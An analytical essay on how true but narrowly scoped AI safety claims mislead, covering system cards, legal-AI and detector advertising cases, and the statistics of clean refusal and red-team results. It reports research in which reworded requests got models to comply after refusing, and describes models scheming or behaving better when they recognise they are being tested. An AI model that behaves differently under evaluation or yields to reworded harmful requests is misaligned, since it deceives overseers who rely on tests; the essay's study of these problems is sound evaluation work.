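# Narrow AI Safety Claims That Are True but Misleading

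## How a true statement about safety can mislead

AI developers publish statements about how safe their models are. Many of these appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and safeguards. A broad statement such as "our model is safe" commits the developer to very little. A *scoped claim* is a safety statement limited to a named risk, actor, test, model version or period. Researchers have urged developers to make scoped claims, largely because outsiders can check them. But a scoped claim can be entirely accurate and still leave readers with a false belief.

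A hypothetical developer writes, "In tests run in June, model M did not help novices complete task T," where task T is a dangerous procedure. Five parts of this sentence limit what the developer is claiming.

| Part | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "complete task T" | Help with one stage of T, or with a different dangerous task |
| Actor | "novices" | Trained people, or novices working with a trained person |
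| Test conditions | "in tests" | The tools, safeguards, time limit and scoring |
| Model version | "model M" | Later updates, or M with its safeguards removed |
| Date | "in June" | Prompting methods that people have found since |

The sentence literally means that some beginners, working under conditions the developer chose, did no better at T with M than they would have without it. (This is usually described as M giving them no *uplift*.) A hurried reader concludes that M can't help people do T, or simply that M is safe. But the sentence would still be true if M did help graduate students with T and the developer knew it.

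### Why researchers ask for precise claims

A critic can't test the word "safe" on its own. Developers sometimes write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an absolute claim at the top of such an argument is only a placeholder for more specific subclaims, and claims about AI have to be conditional. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, provides a template in which a strong claim should state its object, operating domain, assumptions, time horizon, any adversary, the level at which the outcome was measured, and the remaining failure modes. A claim that omits any of these is incomplete. The sentence about M would be incomplete because it mentions no remaining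 failure modes.

Other proposals would have auditors and reviewers check safety claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors print the developer's original claim beside a restricted version, with the reason for the restriction. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, list its safety claims with their scope and evidence. Researchers who cannot share the evidence for a claim even in confidence could keep the claim as context, but could not use it to conclude that a model is "below threshold".

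A narrow claim can still be strong. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the claims a laboratory can justify depend on its sample size and the rarity of the harm. Under the paper's settings, shifting belief toward safety by a factor of two takes a sample of 138 if the harm rate is one in 100, and 138,629 if it is one in 100,000. The paper concludes that, for common harms, ordinary tests already justify stronger statements than current system cards contain.

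Precise claims also let outsiders prove a developer wrong. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) examined the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They found 56 safety claims in three areas, including self-harm and bias. Outsiders could test only 29 of these by prompting the model; most of the others concerned internal workings or evaluations that outsiders could not repeat. An existing collection of harmful requests was relevant to 17 of the 29, and refusal was the right behavior to test for in nine of those 17. The team then reworded the requests in 1,836 ways. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with the reworded one. Human checkers confirmed only 19 of these, but those 19 contradicted six of the nine claims. The same results would not have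 contradicted a vague assurance. The test did not cover the other 47 claims.

One of the counterexamples is open to dispute. In discussing a standard test of bias in question answering, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 abstains too often but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues asked the model for slurs against Asian Americans, which it listed five times out of five, and they treat this as contradicting the claim. Anthropic could answer that its sentence was about one test. The context that makes the claim checkable also gives Anthropic a way to defend it.

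### Four routes to a false belief

The main objection to scoped claims is that the developer chooses the scope, starting with the *threat model*, a statement of who or what could cause harm, by which route and with what resources. If the threat model for T contains only novices, even a flawless trial of novices answers only the question the developer chose to ask, not the questions other people have. Better testing does not fix this. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that automated testing searches a stated threat model efficiently but never finds a harm that the threat model omits. The remedy for such omissions is to bring in evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developer's.

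At least one developer has promised to guard against this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's commitment to make "a compelling case" that it has left no substantial threat model unevaluated. That is the right promise, but the provision for outside checking is much weaker. The company "expects" independent validation of its threat modelling, and only in connection with its security standards.

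Favourable *test conditions*, meaning the prompts, tools, safeguards, effort and scoring behind a result, are harder for a reader to spot. The evaluation researcher Lawrence Chan gives a small example from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a multiple-choice exam when prompted to reason step by step, and compared this with scores for other models that had no such prompting. Under the same method as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Scoring can matter more than prompting. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, it split the task into five stages. By Chan's account, adding the stages together gave a statistically significant gain for experts. OpenAI treated them as five separate tests, which raises the threshold for significance, and reported no significant effect. Such corrections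 are ordinary statistical practice, but a reader who sees only "no significant effect" cannot tell that OpenAI had a choice of method.

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, even if nobody has arranged favourable conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential, P_T − P_D, as the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes (acts covertly against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use stays under 10%. If recognising the test suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the differential is −0.20 and the rate in use is 25%, although it is still true that the rate in tests was 5%. They also prove that the differential cannot be calculated from an average over both settings. For example, a model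 that shows a behaviour in every test-like setting and never in use has the same average, one half, as a model that shows it half the time in both.

The 20-point gap is hypothetical, but there is real evidence of recognition. Anthropic found internal signs of it on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic did not report whether the models also behaved differently on those problems.

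A developer can also leave out a risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers list in model cards, which are short documents describing a model, with harms recorded in a database of AI incidents. Malicious use makes up more than 22% of the recorded harms but 4% of the risks that developers list. The gap doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, because the percentages come from two different lists and the database includes only harms that somebody noticed. Still, a reader who relies on the developers' list to learn what goes wrong will badly underestimate malicious use.

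*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that developers have reason to disclose selectively. It also raises the worry about "safetywashing", or disclosure that creates an appearance of safety without improving it. It argues that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain if a model card has to agree with the developer's usage policy and licence. This seems only partly right, because comparing the three documents exposes contradictions between them but does not reveal a risk that all three omit.

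A true statement can also become misleading as people repeat it. Few people read a system card; most see its *headline*, the short sentence others use to summarise and repeat it. "M did not help novices in June" becomes "M doesn't help people do T", and then "M is safe", without anyone having to lie. In Chan's experience, the headline claims in AI press releases often mislead, while the specific claims beneath them are almost always correct.

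A qualifier can even disappear inside the original document. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the text of the Google DeepMind safety case often referred to "severe harm via scheming", while the top line of its summary diagram had only "severe harm". To keep misleading claims from spreading, *Frontier Lag* (2026) recommends that published evaluations state the model version and the method of elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability. Journalists could then quote these details, but careless ones may still leave them out.

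### Implicature, half-truths and paltering

*Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher Paul Grice (1975), gives the standard account of how true words produce beliefs that go beyond them. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, and in particular that the speaker is giving as much information as the occasion requires. Grice calls what they conclude from that assumption, beyond the literal content, an *implicature*. In his best-known example, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The teacher knows the pupil and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that he must be unwilling to write that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

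That teacher wants the reader to notice the gap. Grice contrasts him with a speaker who breaks the same rule quietly and so is "liable to mislead". The sentence about M can have either effect, depending on who reads it. A specialist notices the word "novices" and asks about experts. A hurried reader assumes that the developer would have mentioned experts if they had done better with M. For that reader, the qualifier makes the claim more reassuring because it sounds careful.

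A true statement can carry a false implicature, but the speaker can cancel it. In this case, adding "We did not test experts" would do so. An open refusal to say more would also cancel it, though less helpfully, as when Grice's speaker says his lips are sealed. A visible redaction, where a developer removes a passage before publication and marks the gap, has some of the same effect.

Philosophers disagree about whether misleading people with a true statement is morally better than lying to them. In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul argues that in general it is not. On her definition, setting aside slips and figures of speech, people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth. Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", spoken after the relationship had ended, was therefore misleading but not a lie. Jonathan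 Adler, drawing on Kant, has argued that hearers are responsible for their own inferences, so a misleader is only partly responsible for the false belief. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty when the victim has walked carelessly through a dangerous area. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was not fully persuaded, because a mugging victim need not do anything, whereas a misled hearer has to form the belief. Whichever view of blame is right, the hearer ends up believing something false.

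Two narrower terms are useful for safety reports. A *half-truth* is a true statement that misleads because it omits a fact needed to understand it. The sentence about M is a half-truth if the developer knows about the graduate students. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines *paltering* as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from both false statements and mere silence. In *Paltering*, the founding essay on the subject, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) note that one of them, a tournament bridge player, could tell people he "got to the finals" of a world championship and leave out that a tenth of the pairs do. Paltering is attractive because it is deniable. If a listener complains, the speaker can point to the exact words, and listeners often mishear careful wording, especially at second hand.

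Paltering, as Schauer and Zeckhauser use the word, requires an intention to mislead, so saying that a company palters accuses it of that intention. Thomas Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, also treats deception as intentional and proposes distinguishing it from misleading. The distinction matters here because a reader's false belief comes from the words, the omission and the reader's own assumptions. The sentence about M therefore has the same effect whether the developer hid a trial with experts or never thought of running one.

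Chan describes a seemingly innocent case. Anthropic compared its Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 using the scores OpenAI had published at GPT-4's launch, which he considers reasonable. But a newer GPT-4 beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results, so readers who thought Opus was well ahead were wrong.

### Reduction or relocation

Precise wording may make misleading communication rarer by removing some false beliefs, because readers can see the limits of a claim and critics can refute it. Alternatively, it may only shift the problem from how a claim is worded to what people choose to test, report or omit.

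If the reduction view is right, people who read a scoped claim will judge the risk more accurately than people who read a vague one, which experiments can test. Refuted claims will also be corrected, and developers held to exact wording will begin to test more actors and more risks. If the relocation view is closer to the truth, wording will become more exact while the tests behind it stay narrow or become easier to pass. The strongest evidence for relocation would be a case where an outside reviewer or a court revealed a result that a developer had left out and that would have changed readers' conclusions.

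Moshood and colleagues found some evidence for each side. Outsiders could contradict six claims because they were specific, but could not test 27 claims with prompts at all. The conference proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues leans toward the relocation view. A typical claim in its survey of current practice is that an outside team found no uplift "above threshold" for weapons of mass destruction. The phrase sounds exact, yet developers almost never publish the test protocol or the reason for the threshold. Audits have a similar problem. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that developers may tune models to the cues an audit is known to check while the models remain unstable elsewhere.

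Both answers could also be right, but for different readers. A specialist with the full system card may be misled less often than before, while someone who reads only the headline is misled just as much.

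## Accuracy figures in AI advertising

Advertisements for ordinary AI products are useful for checking whether precise claims mislead people less than vague ones, because outsiders have tested some of the products and regulators have challenged some of the figures. Three cases stand out: a legal research tool, a detector of AI-written text and a program that drafts hospital notes. In each, the meaning of the claim depended on a definition or test that the seller had chosen.

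### "Hallucination-free" legal citations

A language model hallucinates when it presents false or invented information as fact. Lawyers have reason to fear this, because a court has sanctioned a New York lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, launched an assistant called Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and advertised its "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Serena Wellen, a vice president at the company, wrote in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* that the citations were "100% hallucination-free". She also wrote that no AI tool was completely accurate and that the company was not promising perfection.

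The important word was "linked". LexisNexis checks the citations in an answer against its own database, and a citation without a hyperlink is one it could not validate, as its chief product officer explained in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LexisNexis therefore promised only that a linked case exists, but a busy lawyer could easily take "hallucination-free" to mean that the case supports the answer and that the answer is right. Even the specialist press blurred the difference. The full headline of LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) said hallucination-free "answers", although the article correctly said "citations".

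In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. The set included 80 general research questions, some from bar exams, 70 questions about law that varies by place or had recently changed, 30 that asked for simple facts, and 22 that contained a false premise. The team graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen those grades, agreed with 85.4% of them in a sample.

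Their definition of a hallucination was much broader than LexisNexis's. It covered any answer that contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. They called an answer incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave correct information without citing authority for it.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
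| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. They search a collection of legal documents and pass the results to a language model along with the question. This helps, but it can still fail in several ways. Poor searching contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI. In the Westlaw tool, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about documents that often seemed relevant.

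Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case with a real citation, decided by a different judge. That citation is acceptable under LexisNexis's narrow definition of "hallucination-free". The researchers point out that a tool could also meet this definition by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

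That is a fair criticism, though the narrow promise has some value. Lawyers can be sanctioned for citing invented cases, and a link to a real case at least lets them read it. The researchers think citations that don't support the claim may be more dangerous than invented ones because they are harder to notice. They also mention a law professor's report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025 before that year began. The researchers don't specify whether those citations had links, but if they did, the narrow promise was also false.

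### How the vendors replied

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practice guides, not case law. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong tool for the questions, and LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) agreed that the comparison was unfair. But the company had refused three requests for access to the right tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. When it later granted access, that tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. A Thomson Reuters executive had earlier said that searching a legal database cut hallucinations in Westlaw AI-Assisted Research "to nearly zero".

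Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, responded that Thomson Reuters had measured accuracy of approximately 90% "based on how our customers use it", and that the researchers had included kinds of question that customers rarely or never ask. Both sets of figures could be correct, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose and say that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. But only the vendors know what everyday use looks like, so outsiders cannot check the 90%. The results also count against Dahn's explanation, because the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which seem the most artificial, and did worse on the questions closest to real legal work.

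LexisNexis used the study as advertising in an article titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which reported that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters's. That was true of Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, but when the researchers later tested the comparable Westlaw tool, the ratio was about one and a half. The article admitted in its text, but not in its title, that the products were not an exact match.

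LexisNexis later reissued Wellen's article as *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (2024), replacing "hallucination-free" with "verified and reliable". The new wording seems no better. Anyone could test a narrow reading of the old claim by clicking on the links. "Reliable" is harder to test and arguably a stronger claim, because a reliable citation should support the point it is cited for.

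By contrast, Dahn conceded in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that people often define "hallucination" narrowly, as fabrication, and that customers may care just as much about wrong answers based on real cases. He preferred the word "errors" and added that even if only 1% of answers contained them, lawyers would still have to check every answer. LexisNexis (2025) similarly says users must vet every linked citation before relying on it.

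The rates in the table are out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its assistant soon after the researchers finished testing the first. Yet LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) still repeated the 2024 findings. Readers who take such figures as current may make the opposite mistake and think the tools are worse than they are.

Newer tests do not show how good the two companies' tools have become. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with human lawyers on 200 research questions. The four AI products finished within four points of each other and ahead of the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). One of the vendors, Alexi, advertised 80% accuracy against 71% for the lawyers. These scores come from different questions and a different marking scheme,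 so they cannot be compared directly with the 2024 scores. The market leaders are also missing from the published results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its scores made public. If vendors withhold poor results, readers of the remaining scores will overestimate the industry even though every published number is correct.

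### Workado and the 98 percent detector

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Workado claimed the tool was over 98% accurate "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The company's website also said in 2023 that the tool had been trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays. A buyer checking a blog post or marketing copy would naturally have assumed the figure applied to it.

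The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US agency for consumer protection, disputed Workado's claims in its complaint. It alleged that Workado had not built or trained the underlying model but had taken it from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, CyberScoop reported. The model had actually been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had never tested whether the model would be as accurate on the marketing copy and other plain writing that customers usually submitted, according to a passage of the complaint quoted by Truth in Advertising, a consumer group. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the model to be 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

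An FTC official called this "no better than a coin toss", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. Whether that is fair depends on what the 53% measures. The FTC's announcement describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content, but Truth in Advertising describes it as the share of AI-written text that the tool identified correctly. If the second description is right, the comparison also requires the rate at which the tool wrongly flagged human writing. A detector that catches 53% of AI text and never flags human writing is weak, but much better than a coin toss.

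Workado settled, so no court examined the evidence. The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence and requires it to notify its customers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the order to August 28, 2025.

If the FTC's account is right, Workado's claims were false. The company advertised its model for "all types of text" although it was suited to only one, and it misdescribed the training data. The accuracy claim would have been true but misleading if the model had been 98% accurate on academic abstracts and Workado had printed "98% accurate" in large type with "on academic text" underneath. Many bloggers would still have bought the product, and the FTC would have had a harder case to make.

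### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and drafts notes for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Healthcare Dive reported that the company's advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations under 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones under one per 100,000, which is the same limit. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement over these claims, which he called the first of its kind.

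Public accounts of the case do not explain how Pieces defined a "severe" hallucination. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes hallucination broadly, as output that is "incorrect or misleading", but the word "severe" excludes most of that output. A doctor might assume that a severe hallucination is any error that could change a patient's treatment. Pieces could have meant something narrower, and a stricter definition would have lowered the advertised rate without any change to the software.

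The claim as quoted also leaves unclear what the 100,000 things are. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. For 5.4 million summaries, the claimed rate allows up to 54 severe errors if it is per summary, or up to 1,080 if it is per statement and each summary contains, say, 20 statements.

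Demonstrating such a low rate also takes a lot of testing. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 outputs with no such error. A person or program has to check each output, and any severe errors they miss make the rate look lower than it is.

The attorney general's investigation found the metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal, a publication on health privacy, that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces said the agreement was not a financial settlement.

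The five-year agreement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its advertised metrics mean or to have an independent auditor substantiate them. A published definition would let a hospital judge whether "severe" covers the errors it worries about, but would not show that Pieces had counted those errors properly. An auditor could confirm the count, but readers could still misunderstand "severe".

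Pieces also complained, with some justification, that the Texas Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. The attorney general announced that the investigation had found "deceptive claims", but wrote a few lines later only that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals.

### When a true claim is legally deceptive

A literally true advertisement can still be deceptive under American law. The FTC (1983) considers an advertisement deceptive if it contains a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The FTC judges the advertisement as a whole, by the *net impression* it leaves. If reasonable people could read it in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading, even if only a significant minority read it that way.

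Intent is not part of this test, so regulators do not need to prove that a seller was paltering. Because the policy counts omissions, it also covers half-truths.

The FTC also considers how a reasonable member of an advertisement's target group would understand it, so it would judge an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. LexisNexis could therefore argue that lawyers are especially likely to notice a word like "linked". But accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Litton, a maker of microwave ovens, advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed in fine print that they came only from agencies Litton had authorized. The FTC held that the fine print was not enough. Litton had in effect chosen a favorable test and stated its limits where few people would see them.

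The most instructive court case involves Kraft, which advertised in the 1980s that each of its Singles cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk, and linked this to the calcium that children need. The milk figure was accurate, but processing removes about 30% of the calcium. The FTC charged Kraft with implying that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more than most imitation slices, which contained about as much as Kraft's.

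Kraft had tried to fix the wording by changing "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces", and later by adding small print stating that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. An administrative judge found these changes too confusing and inconspicuous to correct the impression. In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FTC's order because "even literally true statements can have misleading implications". The court reasoned that most shoppers would not know that processing removes calcium.

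Kraft also argued that the difference did not matter to consumers, citing its own survey, in which only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they knew about it. The court gave more weight to Kraft's survey finding that 71% of respondents rated calcium as very or extremely important to their decision to buy, and to the fact that Kraft had kept running the advertisements after warnings from a television network, its own advertising agency and a consumer group.

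In Kraft's case the missing fact was already known, but with AI products it may be the result of a test that nobody has run. The FTC treats an objective claim as implying that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a claim without one is deceptive in itself. The agency can therefore act against a company that never tested its product on the texts its customers use, without first proving how badly the product does on them.

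### Are precise claims easier to punish?

Numbers in advertisements are useful legally because regulators can challenge them more easily than vague praise. The FTC generally does not pursue *puffery*, praise so exaggerated or subjective that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. Specific factual claims are not exempt, because their meaning is plain from the words and the FTC presumes that they matter to buyers. Workado also called its detector "one of the most trusted", but the allegations that decided its case concerned the 98% figure and the training data, which investigators could check.

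Kraft warned the court that if regulators go after factual advertisements because they might imply something false, companies will replace them with soft "feel good" ones that tell buyers nothing. The judges rejected this as a reason to overturn the order. LexisNexis's move from "hallucination-free" to "trustworthy" looks like what Kraft predicted, although LexisNexis may have had other reasons.

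The puffery defense is narrow, however. The FTC rejected it for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertisement encouraged people to take the phrase seriously. The agency generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, and it has demanded "scrupulous accuracy" in claims about product safety. A developer that advertised "our model is safe" could not count on a regulator to treat the claim as puffery, particularly if it came from the company's own safety experts.

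The argument for numbers is also much stronger for false figures than for true ones that mislead. A regulator can show that a figure is false by repeating the measurement, but to show that a true figure misleads, it must first establish what the advertisement implied. The Seventh Circuit let the FTC rely on its own reading of an advertisement when the implication is reasonably clear, though it conceded that there was a compelling case for using consumer surveys more often. Private parties can sue over false advertising under a separate federal law, the Lanham Act, but courts in those cases generally expect outside evidence of what buyers understood. A company worried about lawsuits therefore gains some protection by narrowing a claim until it is literally true, even if its customers still believe the broader version.

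Such claims can still be illegal. In another case the FTC found that Novartis, which sold Doan's back-pain pills, had made the literally true claims that the pills worked for back pain and that they contained an ingredient rival products lacked. According to the appeals court's opinion on FindLaw, the FTC held that together, the two claims implied that the ingredient made Doan's better than its rivals, for which there was no evidence.

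A case against the original Lexis+ AI slogan would have been closer. The lawyers suing would have had to show that reasonable lawyers took "hallucination-free linked legal citations" as a promise about the answers. LawSites' headline would have helped them. LexisNexis would have pointed to Wellen's remark that the company was not promising perfection, and the court would have had to decide how many readers read far enough to see it.

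## Clean results on refusal tests and red-team exercises

Many safety claims about AI models rest on tests in which the model refused every request it should have refused. For example, Anthropic reported in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model had refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. This claim is far more precise than "our model is safe", because it specifies the model, the task and the number of requests. How much it shows about the model's safety depends on whether 150 requests are enough and whether they resemble what people will later ask.

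A refusal test is a fixed list of requests like this one. In *red-teaming*, people or programs play the attacker and look for failures. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, another US agency, adds examples such as discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior. Georgetown University researchers complain in CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that people apply the word to every kind of AI testing, although red-teaming should be only one phase of it. "We red-teamed the model" could therefore describe months of expert work or one run through a standard list.

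### What zero harmful answers can show

The simplest conclusion from a clean result is an upper limit on the *harm rate*, the share of such attempts that produce a harmful answer. A model with a harm rate of 2% would get through 150 attempts without a failure only about 5% of the time. Anthropic could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 2% for requests like those it tried. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an exact limit of one in 174 for zero failures in 520 attempts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench. It recommends that developers publish such a limit instead of saying only that they observed no harmful outputs.

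Developers usually want to make the stronger claim that the clean result makes the model more likely to be safe. To measure this, the paper compares two hypotheses. The harm rate is *h* if the risk is elevated and *r* × *h* if the risk is acceptable, where *r* is between 0 and 1. With *h* = 1% and *r* = 0.5, the question is whether the model fails once in 100 attempts or once in 200.

If the attempts are independent, a model with the elevated rate gives *n* harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − h)^n. A model with the acceptable rate does so with probability (1 − rh)^n. The odds of safety double when the riskier model is half as likely as the safer one to produce a clean result:

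((1 − h) / (1 − rh))^n = 1/2

Taking logarithms gives:

n = ln 2 / [ln(1 − rh) − ln(1 − h)] ≈ ln 2 / [h(1 − r)]

For *h* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.6931 / 0.005038 = 137.6, so the developer needs 138 clean attempts. The riskier model would pass a test of that length about 25% of the time and the safer one about 50%. The simpler equation (1 − rh)^n = 1/2 therefore gives almost the same answer at *r* = 0.5, but it is far off for other values of *r*.

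A harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many attempts, because *h* is in the denominator. The paper arranges the results as a ladder of claims, here with *r* = 0.5. The formula reproduces the first row.

| Claim after a clean result | h = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of safety have doubled | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate h would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
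| The odds of safety have risen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of safety have risen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test sets that the paper examines has 2,100 items, which is enough for every claim in the first column but only for the weakest claim in the second. If a developer can run at most 100,000 attempts, no clean result can even double the odds for a harm of one in 100,000, and the paper advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence. The standard in the bottom row is reasonable, because a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need it.

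Doubling the odds is also less reassuring than it sounds, because turning even odds into two to one still leaves a one-in-three chance that the risk is elevated. "Acceptable" means only that the failure rate is *r* times the elevated one, so in the first column an acceptable model still fails once in 200 attempts. With *h* at 1%, a developer who sets *r* at 0.1 needs 77 clean attempts to double the odds, while one who sets it at 0.9 needs 687, yet both could truthfully say that their tests doubled the odds that the model is safe.

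The paper's own defense of clean results is easy to misread. It calculates that, with 520 attempts and a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. As the paper acknowledges later, that harmful answer would count in the model's favor, though most readers will assume it counts against the model. A tester would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so a single failure suggests the lower rate. For harms rarer than about one in 750, a single failure carries more evidence than a clean result from 520 attempts. At one in 10,000, it carries about 26 times as much and does count against the model.

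### What counts as an attempt, and as harm

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but many test requests are variations on a few templates, and a model tends to handle similar requests in the same way. The standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of similar requests and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 requests are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

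Red-team exercises need a bigger correction. If testers adapt each request to the last reply, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the model and sent more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic doesn't use the rule of thumb to turn that total into a limit of roughly one in 2,200. Doing so would be wrong because the testers were working through a set of tasks, not making 6,500 separate attempts.

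A single red-team campaign can still be strong evidence. If a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, its failure to break a model raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. Getting the same increase from ordinary testing would take about 4,400 requests for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. If the team would break even an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure raises the odds by only 50%. A developer can estimate how often the team would break an unsafe model by having it attack a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to the paper, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

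Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. The most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. The 74% is a share of requests, not of answers. Nobody asks the same question 10,000 times, but a popular service may receive similar questions from very many people. If one request in a million produces a harmful answer, a service that handles a million requests a day will produce about one harmful answer a day.

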